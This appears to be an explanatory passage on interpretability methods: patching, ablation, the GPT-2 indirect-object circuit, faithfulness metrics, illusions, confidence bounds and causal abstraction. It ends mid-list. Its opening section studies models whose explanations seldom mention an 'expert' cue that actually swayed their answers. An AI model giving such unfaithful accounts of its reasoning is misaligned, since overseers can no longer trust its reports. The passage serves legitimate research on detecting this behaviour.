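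The experiment put a sentence before each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was, for instance, (B). The named option was always wrong. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, two of the models mentioned the expert less than 2 per cent of the time and the third 6.4 per cent. The question was whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue.

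One way to look for this is to copy activations from the run in which the model answers into the run in which it explains. In Qwen3-1.7B, this shifted the model's predictions for the first word of its explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. But activations from a run whose cue named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue named. The cause was a misalignment of token positions. After Eftekharizadeh corrected it, the difference between the two cues was still indistinguishable from zero.

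The main experiment used a direction for each pair of answer options. For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded the activations under two cues naming different wrong options and subtracted one from the other. A simple model with one vector per option letter predicted these differences on held-out questions with an R² of 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the layer encodes which option the cue named. The direction for a pair of options is the difference between their two vectors, scaled to length 1. Erasing it sets an activation's coordinate along it to zero, as in Hao and Linzen's formula with α at 1.

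Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B moved the explanation by 0.0028, about 0.25% of the effect of changing the cue. This was small but statistically clear, and in all three repetitions it exceeded the effect of erasing a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations, which is the last control many papers would have included.

Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the option letters separately for each training question and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. Erasing this direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect, with edits of similar size. The claim failed because a rule fixed before the test required that share to be reliably below half.

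The failure was only partial, because the original direction still had a reliably larger effect than the scrambled one in two of the three repetitions. The scrambled direction may also contain real information about the cue, because it is a mixture of the differences that changing the cue produced. With at most seven option letters, those differences lie mostly in six dimensions, and a mixture of them should too. The control is therefore a strict test of whether the direction for this particular pair of options matters, but it is less suited to testing whether the model uses any information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh calls it a stress test for a separate reason, which is that scrambling also changes which pairs of options occur in the training data.

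### The result that passed

The study also tested a replacement edit, which sets the component along the direction to the value it has when the cue names the other option. The table gives the results for both edits on the same scale as before, and includes a fourth model that Eftekharizadeh added later under the same rules.

| Model | R² of the direction | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Outcome |
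|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | Replacement effect clear but tiny, fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Scrambled direction reproduces most of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Passes on replacement |

In every repetition on Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the activations' component along the cue direction had a larger effect than replacing the component along the random or scrambled direction. But this might simply be because the edit was larger. Although every direction had length 1, the activations differed more along the cue direction, so replacing that component changed them about three times as much as replacing the scrambled one and twelve times as much as replacing the random one.

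The scrambled direction produced 16 to 23 per cent of the cue direction's effect with an edit 36 to 39 per cent as large. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, edits of equal size would raise that share to roughly 40 to 65 per cent, a range that includes the limit of one half. The imbalance in size is hard to avoid with replacement edits, because they are largest along a direction that captures the difference between two cues. Eftekharizadeh recorded the pass and left the rule unchanged, but did not treat the pass as clean evidence of causal use.

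Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining. The model might be responding to the disagreement rather than to which option the expert named, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

Results from the same model show why the final test needs fresh data. On the questions set aside for checking the design, erasing the cue direction had a statistically clear effect of 0.0018, with the expected sign. On the test questions, the estimated effect was −0.0006, and its interval included zero.

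### Why a failed control does not refute a claim

When a control fails, Eftekharizadeh's rule is to call the claim "not established". The model might still use the cue through other directions, at other positions, or in a form that linear edits do not affect, or the effect might be too small for the experiment to detect. These possibilities do not make the original evidence valid, but they mean the researcher cannot conclude that the explanation does not depend on the cue.

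The claim that BERT uses grammatical number could fail a control and still be true. A probe for number would probably also do well on a BERT with random layers, because the tokens already indicate number. But Hao and Linzen's edits at layer 8 are good evidence that BERT uses it.

A researcher who argues that an effect is absent needs to show that the experiment would have detected it. Eftekharizadeh had some evidence of this from earlier work with a differently worded cue, where 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the *answer*. This shows that the method could find a large effect, but not that it could find a small one in the explanation. An interval around the estimate allows a more precise conclusion. After the correction for token positions, the copying experiment was still consistent with a cue-specific effect of about 2 per cent of the effect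 of changing the cue, so it is evidence against a large effect by that route but not against a small one.

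## Intervention experiments on model components

The misaligned tokens in Eftekharizadeh's copying experiment are one of many details that can change an intervention's result. Most of the others are harder to notice because they are choices that look reasonable at the time.

### Patching and ablation step by step

Activation patching takes three runs of the model, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. An example prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

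1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on this sentence and saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right ending becomes "John", and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the corrupted sentence again but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. The later layers recompute from there.

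To score the output, researchers often use logits, the numbers a model assigns to tokens before it converts them to probabilities. Here the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John", and a negative difference means that the model prefers "John". The normalised recovery is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

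Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run. The recovery is (0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.6. A component that has no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean behaviour scores 1. Scores can also fall outside this range. A patched difference of −4.2 would give a recovery of −0.1, meaning the component's clean activation pushes the model away from "Mary".

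In an ablation, the researcher runs the model on the normal sentence and replaces a component's activation. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.8, the ablation has removed 20 per cent of the logit difference.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose either of two heads can supply the name "Mary" on its own. Removing one of them changes nothing, so neither is necessary, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so each is sufficient. If the model instead needs both heads, removing either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. A researcher who only removes heads one at a time would therefore miss both heads in the first case, and one who only restores them one at a time would miss both in the second.

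*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the four versions of the test for a whole circuit.

| Run | Change | Result that supports the circuit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | The behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
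| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

Of the two sufficiency tests, ablating everything outside the circuit is usually harder to pass than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. When a researcher restores the circuit, clean information can spread from it into other components. Ablating those components confines the information to the circuit.

### The indirect object circuit

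The best-known application of these methods is a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. The researchers built the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

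On the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model on this task. The figures may differ because of how the answers were scored, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word first.

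Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output using a method they called path patching. They took one head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only on the direct path from that head to a chosen target, such as the final logits. The other heads kept their original values. When replacing a head's output greatly reduced the logit difference, they made that head a new target and looked for the heads that influenced it.

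"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Early in the model, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this on to three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10, steering their attention away from "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. Two "negative name movers" lower the logit of the name they attend to, possibly to reduce the loss from confident mistakes.

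Several experiments tested what these heads do, as well as whether they matter. To test whether the name movers copy, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also tested what the duplicate-detecting heads pass on. Patching the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference. Changing the information about where "John" first appeared produced at least 88 per cent of that reduction, while changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8 per cent. The duplicate-detecting heads therefore mostly send a location, which the name movers then avoid.

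The account also implies that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With a sentence that repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

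The circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact throughout the main experiments, and when they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the whole circuit, they kept its heads at the positions where each is supposed to act and replaced all other head outputs with averages. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the full model *M*, and *F*(*C*) that of the circuit *C* with everything else ablated. The smaller the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, the more faithful the circuit. The gap was 0.46, where *F*(*M*) was 3.56, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's performance.

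A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task, keeping one and ablating the other gives a perfect faithfulness score. Researchers can detect the omission only by removing the known circuit from the full model and finding that the model still works.

Completeness generalises this check. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit, the score

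|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. There are far too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The random sets and whole classes gave small scores, but the deliberate search found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition, and they say so.

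Faithfulness alone was not enough. A simpler circuit that left out the negative name movers and some other heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. But it was easier to prove incomplete, because removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to make it diverge from the model.

Minimality requires every component to contribute to the circuit. For each head *v*, there must be some set *K* such that removing *v* after removing *K* substantially changes the circuit's score. Every head met this criterion, though for some the change was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

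In 2024 Shi and colleagues developed formal hypothesis tests for claims about circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the point that large patching effects do not by themselves make a circuit well defined. It adds a stricter form of minimality, under which removing any single component must make the circuit match the model less well. A head that only acts as a spare would fail this condition but could pass Wang and colleagues' version, which allows the researcher to remove the heads it stands in for.

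A formal test also requires the researcher to specify how large a change must be to count. A 1 per cent change in the score means little unless the researcher knows how much the score changes when they remove an attention head that plays no part in the task.

### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over the copying. They named the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the removal. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

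Ablation understates what a component normally does when later components compensate for its loss. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 1.8 when it is removed. Ablation then shows a loss of only 0.2. Path patching to the logits would show the full 2.0, because it keeps the later heads at their original values and so measures the head's direct contribution rather than what the model loses without it. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that backup behaviour can also hide a component's role when researchers patch it in larger language models.

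### Activations the network never produces

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Real text doesn't produce such embeddings, so the model may behave in ways it never does on real text. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing a word with a similar one, as in the John and Mary example.

On normal sentences, the name movers' average attention to the right name was 0.58. After word replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names exchanged. After noise, their attention was split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, the recovery was 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise. A researcher who had used only noise might have concluded that the S-inhibition heads carry half the relevant information, when the noise had also disrupted the name movers,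 which read that information.

The choice between noise and word replacement also affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, restoring groups of MLP layers after noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. After word replacement, the peak was two to five times lower. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise result is false, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, word replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend word replacement where a suitable word exists, because the corrupted prompt remains an ordinary sentence.

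Even with ordinary sentences, the results depend on which word researchers change. Changing the second "John" traces the information about which name is repeated, and Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers this way. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

### The choice of metric

Measuring success by probability can hide components that work against the right answer. In the corrupted run, GPT-2 small gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant below −0.027. One negative name mover scored −0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, and Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers when they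 used it.

The logit difference between John and Mary cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between the two names, but a researcher who wants to know why the model outputs a name at all needs a different metric.

### Zero, mean or resampled values

Every ablation has to replace the activation with something, and each replacement removes different information.

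| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | Later layers may rely on its usual average |
| Mean over reference prompts | What varies across those prompts | The result depends on which prompts they are |
| Value from another prompt (resampling) | What differs between the two prompts | The new value can carry misleading information |

Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated component's activation with its mean over sentences with three different names, calculated separately for each template. This removed information about the repeated name but kept information about the grammar, so their circuit explains how GPT-2 small selects a name when the next word should be one, but not how the model determines that a name should come next.

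Miller and colleagues tested how much the 87 per cent depended on such decisions. The score fell when they used values from another prompt instead of means, and when they ablated the circuit's heads at positions where Wang and colleagues had left them intact. It rose when they cut individual connections between components instead of whole components. Cutting connections at specific positions best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, and it gave a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

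Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the circuit's score. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 for the model, and 3 and 1 for the circuit. Averaging across prompts first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower score on their data.

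Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

Miller and colleagues showed why there may be no single correct ablation, using a tiny transformer whose program they knew. One of its heads receives the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection that carries it must be part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors on this model because they used resampling, while the answer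 key was based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used connection-level methods and an answer key based on resampling, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The claim determines some of the choices in designing a test. A circuit defined by its connections needs a test that cuts connections, and one defined at certain positions needs a test at those positions. Making the remaining choices means deciding which task the circuit should explain. The 87 per cent figure is valid for the procedure that Wang and colleagues used, but it is not a fixed property of the circuit.

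### Patching a single direction

Because features may be directions instead of whole components, researchers also patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and **a** and **b** are the activations on two inputs, patching from **a** into **b** gives

**b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**)**v**.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even when the model does not normally use the direction. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. An input *x* produces the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is the sum of the three units with weights 0, 2 and 1. The network therefore returns *x*, and only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second is connected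 to the output but is zero for every input, or "dormant".

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores the third unit. For an input of 1 the activation is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Their coordinates along this direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Patching from the second input into the first adds (4/√2)(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But the patch produces this output because the difference in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second unit, giving an activation that no input would produce.

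Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the running sum of layer outputs just after it. In an MLP of this size, at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the output.

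In the table, a drop of 100 per cent means the model, on average, no longer prefers the right name. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing its disconnected part.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
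| Learned direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, as expected from the illusion, while the direction in the running sum kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore do not reject the method, but they want evidence beyond a change in the output.

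### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the supposed illusions are ordinary facts about how networks represent information. Activations usually vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a valid direction may have a disconnected part.

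Wu and colleagues made the point with the same three-unit network. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched along that connected part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so Makelov and colleagues' test would count the genuine direction as an illusion.

The calculation uses a vector whose length is only about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way. In a network with a single output, the test cannot distinguish the two directions. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this example, but not for the reason they give. The example is weaker evidence about GPT-2's MLP,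 whose output has 768 dimensions, so two directions can have very different connected parts.

Wu and colleagues also objected that the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, when GPT-2 small gets 91.6 per cent right and their own studies often reach much higher rates. They read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component need not change the answer on its own if it is one of several that contribute, and that three components with effects of this size would change it together.

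Whether the result is an illusion depends on the claim. Patching this direction does move GPT-2 small towards the wrong name. But the whole-layer patch is good evidence against the claim that the model normally uses the layer-8 MLP to pass on the order of the names. That patch carried over everything in the layer, including the learned direction, and slightly strengthened the right answer. The layer might still contain two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because their results suggest that such pairs would then exist in every MLP between two components that communicate.

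### How many runs are enough

A score averaged over prompts needs a confidence interval, because a different sample would give a different average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a standard way to calculate one. The researcher states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, samples from them at random, and limits each score to between 0 and 1. For patching, the score is the result of the recovery formula, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

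Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of runs *n* needed for an interval of half-width ε that misses the true average with probability at most δ:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives ln(40) / 0.005 = 737.8, so the researcher needs 738 runs. Halving the width would take four times as many. The formula requires only that the scores fall within a known range and are sampled independently.

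The 95 per cent guarantee of a confidence interval holds only if the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every 100 runs and stops as soon as the interval looks good has several chances to be misled. If ten checks were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 40 per cent. Successive checks share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

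A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of runs, that all contain the true average at once with probability 95 per cent. The researcher can then look at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, giving the *n*th one

δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²).

These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/*n*² is π²/6. Each interval is wider because it uses only its own share of δ in Hoeffding's formula. Reaching a half-width of 0.05 takes 4,172 runs instead of 738.

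Asiaee reduces the number of runs needed by using intervals based on betting, which require few runs when scores are consistent. The test of whether the true average could be 0.90 uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that scores will be higher. If the average is 0.90, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent, so the researcher can rule out 0.90 once the money reaches that amount. If every score is 0.97 and each bet is the largest Asiaee allows, the money grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 1.035 per run and reaches 20 units after 88 runs.

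### What the intervals show about the GPT-2 circuit

Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 heads on the indirect object task by restoring them in corrupted runs. The table shows how many runs it took to establish that the average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95, with a limit of 2,000 runs.

| Heads | Average recovery | Runs for 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs for 0.90, betting | Runs for 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
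| 3 | 0.964 | Not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Restoring three name movers' activations from a clean run recovers 96 per cent of the behaviour. Those activations already contain the results of the earlier heads' computation, so the experiment shows that the name movers' outputs are enough to deliver the answer, not that the name movers can compute it without the earlier heads. The other 23 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit may therefore still matter. The 96 per cent figure is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent, which came from ablating everything outside the circuit. Asiaee states that the method makes an estimate reliable without showing that the metric captures the right mechanism.

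Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 also hides some of the variation that Miller and colleagues found. Recoveries of 0.6 and 1.4 average 1.0, but reducing the 1.4 to 1 lowers the average to 0.8. The 1.4 then looks the same as a perfect match, even though the patched model behaves differently from the original.

The guarantee covers only one quantity chosen in advance. A researcher who scans all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best one must correct for the number of heads tested. A Bonferroni correction raises the required number of runs from 738 to 1,732 per head, or about 249,000 in total.

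Researchers may also want to test more of the cases where an explanation seems to fail. Asiaee allows this by weighting the results. If a type of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the stated population but 50 per cent of the sample, each of its results counts for 0.2. The weighted average still describes the original population, but this method is not necessarily faster. In tests on a small classifier of handwritten digits, sampling guided by earlier failures took a median of 118 runs to show that a simplified version was unfaithful, compared with 88 for random sampling. To show that another simplified version was faithful, guided sampling took 3,800 runs and random sampling took 1,217.

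## When several explanations fit the same evidence

Running more patches narrows the interval around a circuit's score, but it does not help a researcher choose between two circuits that would both get that score.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria, ignoring trivial differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

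The worry about rival explanations rests on two premises:

1. The evidence is just as likely if explanation A is true as if explanation B is true.
2. A and B cannot both be true.

It follows that the evidence gives no reason to prefer A to B. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = P(A) / P(B) × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B).

If explanations A and B predict the evidence equally well, a researcher who thought A three times as likely as B beforehand should still think so afterwards. The same evidence may count against a third explanation, C. If A, B and C start at 30, 10 and 60 per cent and an experiment rules out C, A rises to 75 per cent and B to 25. A's probability has more than doubled, which is easy to mistake for evidence that A is right and B is wrong.

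When explanations A and B both fit the evidence, a researcher defending A can find an experiment for which they predict different results, show that the two are compatible, or argue that A was more plausible from the start.

### Weak data and spare pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two reasons why rival explanations fit the same evidence. One is underspecification, where the data are too weak to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a researcher trains and tests a probe only on sentences in which the subject is also the last noun before the verb. The probe could be reading the grammatical number of the subject or of the nearest noun, with the same accuracy either way. Sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy" would distinguish the two.

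Overdetermination means the network has several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. In the smallest example, the input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0. The table compares the full network with the four possible circuits.

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
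|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three circuits match the network perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which no rule that treats the two components alike can break. It also rules out the circuit with both components, the only one that describes the whole network. Setting one component at a time is a better test, because only the circuit with both components matches the network in every case.

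One new kind of intervention showed which explanation was correct here, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. We could choose that intervention easily because we knew how the network worked. In a large model, a spare pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The researcher writes an algorithm with named intermediate values and proposes where in the network each value is represented. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network.

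Take a task with four items, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results. The researcher runs it on two inputs:

- In the base input, red, red, blue, green, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is no.
- In the source input, red, blue, green, green, only the right pair matches, so the answer is again no.

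An interchange intervention copies the value for the left pair from the source into the base. Now neither pair matches, and the algorithm's output becomes yes. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold this value, then checks whether the network also outputs yes. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps for which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

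This test is demanding because neither input leads to a yes on its own, so a network could not pass by repeating the answer from either run.

The value may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher usually looks for an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rearranges an activation **h** so that the value has its own coordinates. To make the swap, the researcher computes φ(**h**) for both inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, trains φ to maximize IIA. The usual form of this method restricts φ to rotations and reflections of the activation space.

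### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and test them. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One is "a or b, but not both", which needs an intermediate value for "a or b". Another is "a without b, or b without a", which instead needs intermediate values for "a without b" and "b without a".

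The researchers searched from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. In the first search, they cut the network down in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, they took only two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, including at least one for each algorithm.

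These figures come from one network, but the pattern held across many. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and that of perfect placements from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

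Not all of these explanations conflict in the way premise 2 requires. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if 85 circuits can each compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, it is true of every one of them that "this circuit is sufficient", and a conflict arises when someone claims that one of them is *the* circuit for XOR.

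The task may also exaggerate the problem. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so a neuron has few ways to respond to them and can easily match some logic gate. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. This is evidence that the problem persists in a more realistic task, but those layers were again only three neurons wide, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model.

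### When almost any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, provided that four further conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
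- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

A powerful enough map φ can act as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation, φ can identify the input and write the algorithm's intermediate value into separate coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can look up the answer the algorithm would give and return an activation that makes the network produce it. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

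Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be found in practice, which the proof does not show. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and trained it on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, the one with John and Mary, and the algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded the order of the names. IIA reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The proof assumes a network that performs the task, so the experiment is separate evidence that a flexible map can supply what the model lacks.

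Not every algorithm fitted in practice. On the task with two pairs of items, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. IIA stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing, even with the flexible map. They suspect their map was still too small.

For a practitioner, the most useful result is that the flexible map's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, and a researcher who tested only on familiar names would have missed this. Testing on new names and running the method on a random model both take little effort, and either would have exposed the false fit.

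Restricting φ to linear maps also helped. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored near 100 per cent throughout. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the model stores the order of the names linearly, but say that they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too. There is also good evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. A high IIA therefore supports an algorithm only together with an assumption about how the network stores information.

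### Two accounts of the same arithmetic

The best-known dispute of this kind in interpretability concerns networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and must identify *ab*, the permutation with the same effect as doing *b* and then *a*. Mathematicians call the 120 permutations a group because combining any two gives one of the 120, and each can be undone.

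Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this with matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
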